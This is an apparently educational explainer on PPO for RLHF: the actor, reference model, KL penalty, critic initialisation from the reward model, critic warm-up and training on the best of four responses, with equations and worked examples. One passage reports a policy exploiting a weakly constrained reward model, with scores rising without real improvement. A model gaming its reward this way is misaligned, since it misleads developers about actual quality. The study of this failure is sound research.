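# PPO in RLHF for language models: the actor, reference model and critic, and training on the best of four responses

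## How RLHF uses PPO and its four models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on those predictions. The algorithm most closely associated with RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 as a general reinforcement-learning method. OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that most later accounts follow. In that study, labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3,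 which had not been trained this way.

### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure draws one, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product with one factor per token:

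$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

Reinforcement learning describes a policy that chooses an action in each state and collects rewards. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, apply this to text in the usual way: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The reward is unusual because a response of 300 tokens involves 300 actions but gets a single score, at the end, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to it. Treating the whole response as one action avoids this problem. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that several newer methods do roughly that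 and give every token the same credit, while PPO normally works token by token.

### The three stages

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a pretrained model, which can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions, and train it to imitate example responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of the example's tokens, so training makes exactly those tokens more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from about 40 contractors. Good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

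The next stage turns such comparisons into a reward model. Developers usually start from the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. For each prompt they have a response $y_w$ that a person preferred and a response $y_l$ that the person rejected, and they minimise the pairwise logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

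The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability, as predicted by the Bradley–Terry model, that a person would prefer $y_w$. If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it. A reward of zero therefore has no inherent meaning, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. To collect comparisons efficiently, they asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The resulting scores are noisy. Two labellers from the training team agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some labellers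 predicted the choices of others with about 70% accuracy.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the language model being trained, now called the actor, generates responses to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response, and PPO changes the actor's weights to raise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. People don't write or rank responses during this stage, but developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved actor's responses, train a new reward model and run PPO again.

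### The policy gradient

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms that estimate, from sampled responses, which change of weights would raise the expected reward $J$. They share one formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right],\qquad A_t=G_t-b_t$$

Moving the weights along the gradient of the log-probability makes token $y_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ scales this move, so the token becomes more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. $G_t$ is the reward from token $t$ onwards, and $b_t$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect at that point.

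The formula would still be correct without a baseline, but the updates would be very noisy. Suppose an actor can give only two responses to a prompt, A with a score of 11 and B with a score of 9, and that a single weight (a logit) sets the probability of A, currently one half. Raising the weight makes A more likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A produces an update of 11 × 0.5 = +5.5 and sampling B produces an update of 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5. The average is +0.5, which is right, but half of the individual updates point the wrong way and are nine times too large. Subtracting a baseline of 10 from each score changes the updates to 1 × 0.5 for A and (−1) × (−0.5) for B. Both equal +0.5, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears.

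Real training is never so tidy, but the average stays put for any baseline. Probabilities always sum to one, so raising some must lower others, and the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Multiplying this zero by a baseline still gives zero. The argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the token being evaluated and the actor sampled the tokens from its own distribution. Keeping only the best of four responses violates the sampling condition, because the selected responses score higher than the actor's typical output.

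### The four models

PPO's baseline comes from a model of its own, the critic, which brings the number of models in the standard setup to four. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, describe the common arrangement:

| Model | Starts from | Trained during PPO? | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor (policy) | SFT model | Yes | Prompt and the tokens so far | A probability for every possible next token |
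| Reference model | SFT model | No | Prompt and the actor's response | The probability it would have given each token of that response |
| Reward model | The model fitted to human comparisons | No | Prompt and the complete response | One score for the whole response |
| Critic (value model) | Often the reward model | Yes | Prompt and the tokens so far | At each token, a prediction of the reward still to come |

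The reward model scores a finished response, while the critic predicts, partway through a response, how much more reward the actor will receive. The critic's predictions have to change as the actor changes. The two models are easy to confuse because both output numbers about quality and often start with identical weights.

Santacroce and colleagues put the memory needed for PPO at more than three times that for SFT, and estimated about 220 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model when all its weights are trained. The four models need not be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for all their actors, including the one with 175 billion parameters.

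NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to a current training library, breaks a training step into seven operations. With a reward model supplying the scores and a reference model supplying the penalty, they run like this:

1. The actor generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every complete response.
3. The critic outputs a prediction at each token.
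4. The actor and the reference model each compute the probability of every token in the response. The gap between them sets the penalty for drift.
5. The program combines score, penalties and predictions into one advantage per token.
6. The critic's weights change, to bring its predictions closer to the returns calculated from this batch.
7. The actor's weights change, making tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes of probability.

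The updated actor then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. The library's example configuration makes four passes over each batch, with the advantages held fixed.

### PPO in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence that developers call post-training, and PPO is one option within it. OpenRLHF, an open-source library, still uses PPO with a full critic by default, and also lists several methods without a critic: REINFORCE++, RLOO, GRPO and variants of these. GRPO and RLOO generate several responses to the same prompt and compute the baseline from their average score. This removes the need to store a critic in memory and to train one. Lambert describes training a critic as a problem without established best practices.

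NeMo RL also offers both PPO and GRPO, and NVIDIA calls PPO widely used for alignment but gives no figures. Library support is evidence that engineers maintain PPO, which is weaker than evidence of how many models are trained with it. People may also use PPO for work that differs from classic RLHF. NVIDIA's own PPO example trains on mathematics problems, checks answers automatically instead of using a reward model, and sets the drift penalty to zero, so only the actor and critic affect training.

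### Three uses of best-of-four selection

OpenRLHF's example command generates one response per prompt, and changing one setting raises that to four. Developers choose separately how to use the four responses. One option is best-of-four selection, which keeps the response that the reward model scores highest. Developers can apply it at three points, which are easy to confuse.

At deployment, the system generates four responses to each request, scores them, and shows the user the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model itself doesn't improve, and every request requires four generations and four scorings.

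The best responses can also serve as data for supervised fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning, which generates many responses, keeps the best, trains on them with the SFT loss, and repeats. The score determines which response is selected but does not enter the loss. Training makes every token of the selected response more likely, regardless of how far it outscored the other three.

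Finally, selection can decide which response enters a PPO update. The other three responses are dropped from the batch, and the selected one is processed as usual, with a critic's prediction, a penalty and an advantage at each token. The score is used again in this update, so if the best of four still falls short of what the critic predicted, PPO can make its tokens less likely. This arrangement, winner-only PPO for short, is the main subject here.

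Updating on only the best of four responses saves little time. In one of Santacroce and colleagues' setups, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model by updating only a small set of added weights, each response took 17.2 seconds of inference (running the models without changing them) and 1.5 seconds of updating. At those rates, four responses would take about 75 seconds if all of them entered the update and about 70 if only the best one did. Winner-only PPO therefore has to be justified by how well the actor learns, and the direct evidence so far is discouraging. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on only the best of N responses, it did worse than ordinary PPO on all three of their programming benchmarks.

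## The actor, the reference model and the KL penalty

Winner-only PPO changes which responses enter the update, but like ordinary PPO, it starts with the actor and the reference model as identical copies of the SFT model. Training then changes the actor while the reference model stays frozen, and the KL penalty lowers the actor's reward as it moves away from the reference model.

### Two copies of one model

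The actor and the reference model start out identical, so every token has the same probability under both, and the KL penalty on the first batch is zero. Any later difference between them comes from reinforcement learning.

The SFT model is a good starting point for the actor because PPO can only reinforce responses that the actor generates, and a model that rarely produces a proper answer would give it few good ones to reinforce. The SFT model is also a good reference because developers usually train the reward model on responses from the same model or its close relatives, so the reward model's scores deserve some trust on responses like these. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), a report on a family of Chinese–English models, describes a reward model trained only on responses from that family. Adding responses from other models did not improve its accuracy.

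Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested PPO without SFT in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They normally started both the actor and the reference from a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned for two epochs on a million instruction samples. In the test, they skipped this fine-tuning for the actor. This actor lost much of its ability to produce ordinary language and earned lower rewards than the actor that had started from SFT. They concluded that SFT is indispensable before PPO, but the experiment supports this only for one 7-billion-parameter model with a learned reward model.

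### The objective and its optimum

PPO in RLHF aims to maximise the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

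The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The average is over the actor's responses, so the penalty is large when the actor produces text that the reference would almost never produce.

This objective has an exact solution. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, state it as a formula for the reward in terms of the best policy, and rearranging that formula gives

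$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for $r_\phi$ and put the result into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the actor, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$.

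So the ideal actor is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores doesn't affect this result, because dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels any constant added to all of them. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its score.

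Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 70% and response B 30%, and B scores one point higher:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Probability of B at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9999% |

The last row uses $\beta=0.05$, a value from real training runs. One point of reward then almost eliminates A, which may at first seem far too permissive. Moving all the probability to B raises the expected score by 0.7, but the resulting divergence of $\log(1/0.3)\approx1.2$ adds a penalty of only 0.06 points.

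Real responses are much longer, so the penalty has a stronger effect. If the reference gives a particular 300-token response a probability of $e^{-300}$, an actor that always produced that response would lose $0.05\times300=15$ points to the penalty. It would lose less by spreading its probability over many responses with similar scores. Training also stops well before the optimum. Ivison and colleagues made one pass over about 61,000 prompts in batches of 64, which is about 950 updates. In a run that short, $\beta$ has more effect on how the actor changes during training than on where it would finally settle.

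Zheng and colleagues give the penalty two functions, and splitting the formula shows both:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$H$ is the actor's entropy, which is high when the actor spreads probability over many responses, so the first term encourages variety. The second term encourages responses that are likely under the reference model, which keeps the actor's responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

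### A reward for every token

The penalty divides naturally into tokens, because the log ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Ivison and colleagues define the reward for token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens as

$$r_t=-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r_\phi(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

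Every token carries its own penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Take a three-token response with a score of 1.0 and $\beta=0.05$:

| Token | Log ratio | Actor's probability relative to the reference's | Penalty term | Score | Token reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.49 times | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.22 times | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
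| 3 | 0.6 | 1.82 times | −0.03 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The log ratios add up to 1.2, so the actor is about 3.3 times as likely as the reference to produce the whole response. The total reward is $1.0-0.05\times1.2=0.94$.

The KL penalty becomes a small bonus when a token is less likely under the actor than under the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a guide to OpenAI's original RLHF code, gives an example in which the log ratios of three tokens after one update are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The first two are negative, so the formula gives those tokens positive rewards. (The guide's arithmetic leaves out the formula's minus sign.) The total log ratio of a single response can therefore be negative, although the expected total over responses sampled from the actor cannot.

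That guarantee holds only if the program computes log-probabilities under the same distribution it sampled from. Sampling usually involves a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw outputs to make its choices more or less random. OpenAI's code also divides by the temperature when it computes the log-probabilities. When Hugging Face left this step out in an informal test, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell.

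Developers sometimes override the reward model's score at the last token. Ivison and colleagues replaced it with a large negative number, such as −10, when a response reached the length limit before ending. OpenAI's 2019 code gave −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Under these rules, an unfinished response gets a low total reward even if the reward model scores its text highly.

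### Choosing β

The simplest choice is a constant $\beta$. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, and settled on 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and 0.0325 with a 70-billion-parameter one. With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped considerably as they lowered $\beta$. With the larger one, a weaker penalty worked better. They connect this with earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

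Their results also depended on the test. The lowest $\beta$ they plotted gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so weakening the penalty moved the actor towards responses that GPT-4 prefers. A developer who tuned $\beta$ on that benchmark alone would choose too low a value.

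An adaptive $\beta$ aims at a chosen amount of drift. OpenAI used one in its 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, and Hugging Face gives the rule from the code:

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}-1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\cdot\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps the program counts for the adjustment, and the clip function limits the relative error to 20% in either direction. $\beta$ started at 0.15, and the target divergence was 6. If the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 50%, which the clip function reduces to 20%. Over 500 steps, $\beta$ then rises by 1%, from 0.15 to 0.1515. This slow adjustment keeps one noisy batch from changing the penalty much.

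Ivison and colleagues observe that most recent implementations have moved from adaptive control to a constant KL coefficient. Of the five implementations they compared, only one used adaptive control.

Winner-only PPO with an adaptive $\beta$ should measure the divergence over all four responses, even though it trains on only one. At the optimum, a response's log ratio equals $r/\beta-\log Z(x)$, so among responses to the same prompt, those with higher scores have higher log ratios. Averaging over only the selected responses would therefore overstate the actor's drift, and the controller would raise $\beta$ unnecessarily.

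A third option is to lower $\beta$ on a schedule. Yang and colleagues reduced it from 0.2 to 0.005 over 350 iterations. At the optimum, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 148 with the initial $\beta$ and by about $10^{87}$ with the final one, so by the end the penalty hardly restrains the optimal actor. This schedule keeps the actor close to the reference while the critic's predictions are still poor, and most of the movement comes later.

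Comparing these numbers across projects is risky, because $\beta$ converts divergence into points of reward and each reward model has its own scale. OpenAI's code rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Zheng and colleagues recommend normalising and clipping them, whereas Ivison and colleagues used them unchanged and found PPO fairly robust to differences in range. Differences in scale may partly explain the disagreement about whether the penalty matters. Zheng and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 and found the penalty critical for stable training over longer runs. They report that Anthropic used 0.001 and saw no significant effect.

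### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The token rewards above include the KL penalty, so it enters the critic's targets and the advantages. A token's advantage therefore depends partly on the penalties for later tokens. If an unusual opening leads the actor into a long stretch of text to which the reference model assigns low probability, the opening's advantage falls too.

Developers can instead leave the rewards unchanged and add a separate KL term to the actor's loss. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, did this at Meta with a coefficient of 0.001. He wanted one model to serve as both reward model and critic, which works only if the critic's task is to predict the final score. With the penalty in the loss and no discounting of later rewards, the reward still to come is the same at every token. In the three-token example, it is 1.0 at each position instead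 of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97. If the penalty were in the reward, the critic's targets would also change as the actor drifted, and a fixed reward model could not match them.

The loss version needs some care, because the obvious way to write it does nothing on average. Suppose a program samples a token from the actor and adds $\beta$ times its log ratio to the loss. The reference's probability is a constant, so the gradient is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$. Averaged over the actor's own tokens this is zero, by the same identity that makes a baseline harmless. Half the square of the log ratio works better:

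$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac12\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{2}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

The average of the right-hand side is the gradient of the KL divergence for that token's distribution. A program can also compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary. Either way, the term usually treats the preceding text as given, so an early token is not penalized for the drift it causes later. The two placements therefore produce different updates even with the same $\beta$.

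A KL coefficient of 0.001 has a different effect in the loss than in the reward. Many programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of one. This rescales a penalty inside the reward along with the score, but doesn't change the size of a separate term in the loss.

### The reference model and the old policy

PPO also compares the actor with a second distribution, the old policy, which is the actor as it was when it generated the current batch. The clipping rule uses the ratio between the current actor and the old policy to limit how far one batch can move the actor. For the next batch, the updated actor becomes the old policy and every ratio returns to one. The old policy does not add a fifth model, because the program only has to store the log-probabilities from generation.

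If the reference gives a token a probability of 10% and each batch multiplies the actor's probability for that token by 1.1, it rises to 11%, then 12.1%, and reaches about 26% after ten batches. The ratio to the old policy never exceeds 1.1, which is inside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the log ratio to the reference grows to 0.95. Clipping alone would let this drift continue indefinitely, because it doesn't depend on where the actor began.

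Papers do not always distinguish the reference model from the old policy. The appendix of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* puts the reference model in the denominator of the clipped ratio, whereas Zheng and colleagues use the standard form, which has the old policy there.

Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the old policy with the reference model throughout training. They expected serious damage but saw only some fluctuation late in the run. Combined with a KL penalty, the change made training even more stable, but the final model was worse. This is roughly what one would expect, since clipping relative to the starting model limits how far the actor can move in total and leaves it less room to improve.

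### What the training curves look like

When the KL penalty is too weak, the reward can rise without a matching improvement in the responses. In PPO runs without extra constraints, Zheng and colleagues saw the reward climb and the training losses settle, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. Divergence from the reference model increased sharply, responses grew longer, and a few began to receive scores far above the rest. Perplexity also fell, which means that the actor was assigning high probability to the tokens it chose. It had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model happened to score highly.

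In runs that differed only in the strength of the KL penalty, each weaker penalty gave a higher reward and a larger divergence from the reference model. All of the runs fluctuated at the start, so early instability is a poor guide to whether the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is right.

If the KL penalty is too strong, the divergence stays near zero and the reward levels off early. Near-zero divergence alone does not show that the penalty is too strong, because Zheng and colleagues measured almost no divergence with a coefficient of 0.05 and still saw a clear improvement in response quality. The warning sign is a flat reward together with responses that judges cannot distinguish from the SFT model's.

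Divergence can also rise for reasons unrelated to $\beta$. Hugging Face traced one jump to the Adam optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. The PyTorch version handles a small constant differently from the TensorFlow version that OpenAI had used, and took more aggressive early steps. In one run with a larger GPT-2 model, divergence reached 17.5, against a target of 6. When Nikulkov froze the critic's weights during PPO, divergence was 26% lower at a comparable reward. He suspects that noisy critic updates had caused some of the usual drift.

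### Resetting or dropping the reference

A fixed reference becomes a worse description of the actor as training goes on, and developers may want to replace it with a copy of the current actor. The formula for the optimum shows what this does. If every round of training reached its optimum with the same reward model and the same $\beta$, then after $k$ rounds with a reset between them the result would be

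$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Five rounds at $\beta=0.05$ would thus end where one round at $\beta=0.01$ ends. Although $\beta$ stays the same, each reset lets the actor move further from the original model. Resetting makes more sense when developers also collect comparisons of the current actor's responses and train a new reward model on them, because the new reward model has then been trained on responses like those the new reference produces.

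Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the need for a reference model and frees the memory it occupies. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, whatever probability the reference model gave them. Dropping the penalty is easiest to justify when the score comes from an automatic check that the answer is correct, as in NVIDIA's mathematics example, because such a check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. With a learned reward model, the penalty guards against the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed, and Nikulkov kept the penalty low when training against such a model in 2026.

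## The critic and why it is often started from the reward model

PPO can run without a reference model, but it needs a critic, which developers often make by copying the reward model. The copy then needs further training, because predicting a reward partway through a response is a different task from scoring a finished one.

### Scoring a response and predicting a reward

Suppose an actor is naming the capital of Australia and has written "The capital is" so far. In 70% of cases it continues with "Canberra", and the reward model gives the finished response a score of 2. In the other 30% it continues with "Sydney", and the score is −1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the critic should predict the average score at this point, which is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. The advantage is then +0.9 for "Canberra" and −2.1 for "Sydney".

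If training raises the probability of "Canberra" to 90%, the correct prediction rises to 1.7, even though the three words and the reward model haven't changed.

A reward model also outputs a number after "The capital is", but its loss compares only complete responses, so its training doesn't make this number an average of future scores. Suppose it outputs −3, as it might for an unfinished response. With −3 as the baseline, the advantages become +5 for "Canberra" and +2 for "Sydney", and PPO makes the wrong answer more likely whenever the actor gives it. "Canberra" would still become more likely over many samples, because a baseline doesn't change the average update.

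The critic's own loss is usually a squared error. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\psi(x,y_{<t})-G_t\big)^2\right]$$

where $V_\psi(x,y_{<t})$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$ and $G_t$ is the reward that the actor went on to receive. The average squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the mean. A well-trained critic would therefore output 1.1 in the example, although no single response earns 1.1.

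### What developers copy

These models are transformers, which compute a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h_t$, for each position in a text. The hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that position. An output head, usually one linear layer, converts the hidden state into the model's output, which for a reward model or critic is the single number $w^\top h_t+b$. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, this head has 4,097 parameters, out of several billion in the whole model.

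The reward model and the critic can thus have exactly the same architecture and differ only in which outputs the program reads. It reads the reward model's output only after the last token, but it reads the critic's output before each token of the response, because a baseline must not depend on the token it helps to evaluate. The reward model's loss trains only the output after the last token, where PPO needs no baseline because no token follows. A critic newly copied from the reward model therefore starts with untrained outputs at every position PPO uses.

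Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models from seven base models and tested whether they could pick the better of two responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 84% to 94% of the time when he used their outputs at the end of each response, but only 48% to 60% of the time when he used their outputs from halfway through.

Developers also have to decide whether to keep the reward model's head, which is its output layer. Hugging Face kept it in a later study of PPO for summarisation, so the critic's first outputs matched the reward model's, which were mostly negative before the end of the response. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, which describes a family of open models, copied everything except the head. Their critic needed a new output layer, and its first predictions would have been arbitrary. Discarding the head loses little, because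 its few thousand weights are quick to relearn and most of what the reward model has learned is in the layers underneath.

### Starting from the reward model or the SFT model

NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by RLHF*, a tutorial for its NeMo-Aligner library, recommends starting the critic from the reward model so that it provides useful feedback early in training. This is plausible even though the critic's first outputs are poor, because the critic needs to detect the features of a text that affect its score, such as a factual error or a rude tone, and the reward model's layers already detect them. The critic still has to learn what those features imply about an unfinished response. Hugging Face adds, citing earlier work, that starting this way can greatly improve the first updates to the actor and reduce its drift later.

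Cai and colleagues trained one critic that started from the reward model and another that started from the SFT model. The critic that started from the reward model had larger losses in the first few iterations of PPO, but after about 20 iterations its losses were consistently lower and the actor received higher rewards. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that its early losses were larger because the reward model's task differs from the critic's, and that it did better later because the reward model was already better than the SFT model at assessing responses.

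Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison but found that the choice of starting model affected only numerical stability early in training. They had doubted that the critic should start from the reward model, because judging a single token requires basic language ability, which an SFT model has. They therefore built a critic from the SFT model with a randomly initialised head, and it converged to similar results. Training the critic before PPO began made optimisation more stable, and they recommend this generally in place of the usual learning-rate warmup. Their final recipe, PPO-max, still starts the critic from the reward model and then pre-trains it.

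The amount of preference data may explain part of the disagreement. Cai and colleagues trained their reward model on up to 2.4 million comparisons, while Zheng and colleagues used about 30,000 for the Chinese reward model behind most of their PPO experiments. Starting the critic from a reward model trained on about 80 times as many comparisons should help it more. The two teams also used different models and settings, so this explanation is a guess.

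Both comparisons rest on training curves. The InternLM2 test measured reward with the same reward model used to train the actor, so people may not have preferred the responses that scored higher. The evidence for starting the critic from the reward model is one favourable experiment and one that found almost no difference.

### Training the critic before the actor

Developers can reduce the damage from a poor start by training the critic alone first, a step called critic warm-up. The actor generates responses and the reward model scores them as usual, but only the critic's weights change. The critic's task is easier because its targets no longer shift with the actor. The frozen actor is also identical to the reference model, so every KL penalty is zero and the reward still to come is the final score.

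*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's language models, describes such a phase, and so does *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), a study of reward models. The latter gives the usual reason, which is to limit the harm from the critic's inaccurate early estimates. Reported lengths in RLHF are short:

| Source | Training of the critic alone |
|---|---|
| *Qwen Technical Report* | 50 steps |
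| Cai and colleagues | 50 iterations |
| *Probing Preference Representations* | 30 steps |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 steps |

The two warm-ups differ more in the number of responses than in the number of steps. Cai and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts in about 400 iterations, or roughly 500 per iteration, so their warm-up covered about 25,000 responses. *Probing Preference Representations* used batches of 64, so its 30 warm-up steps covered about 1,900.

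Warm-ups of this length remain common outside RLHF. *EasyPPO* (2026), which is about stabilising the critic, used 30 steps in its main comparisons. *Le Critique* (2026) used only 20 critic updates, starting from a copy of the untrained actor with a random head. The paper predicts that a much longer and more varied warm-up would help.

A better guide than the number of steps is explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the natural spread of the rewards:

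$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t-V_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)}$$

Here $V_t$ is the critic's prediction before token $t$. Perfect predictions give 1 and a constant prediction gives 0. A negative value means the critic adds more noise than it removes, so a constant baseline would work better.

*T1* (2026) shows how bad an untrained critic can be when training agents for long tasks in a computer terminal. Without warm-up, the critic's explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. It began at −33.6, so the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times that of the rewards. When the critic had already trained for one epoch on another set of tasks, its explained variance never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. The actor also trained during this warm-up, but the developers kept only the critic.

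Explained variance measures how well the critic predicts returns, but a better critic matters only if the actor benefits. *EVPO* (2026) tested whether it does on two grid puzzles, Sokoban and FrozenLake, where 200 steps of critic-only training improved on ordinary PPO. Replacing the critic's predictions with the batch's average reward as the baseline for the first 25 or 50 steps also worked. This has the advantage that the actor learns while the critic trains. The puzzles have fixed rules and no learned reward model, so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

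Developers can also make the critic learn faster than the actor. Zheng and colleagues gave the critic about 3 times the actor's learning rate, Cai and colleagues 5 times and the *T1* developers 15 times. In a pathfinding test with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio of critic to actor learning rate from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to +0.11. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025) trained an image-reasoning model with a ratio of 5 and four critic updates for every actor update. Its critic started from the same model as the actor, with a randomly initialized head, and training was stable.

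### Why long responses are harder

The most serious objection to copying the reward model comes from Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They trained models to solve competition mathematics problems using long chains of reasoning. With ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter and less accurate soon after training began.

Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to copying the critic from the reward model. A reward model learns to score text at its end, and they found that it tends to give lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions are therefore too low early in a response, which gives early tokens large positive advantages regardless of their quality.

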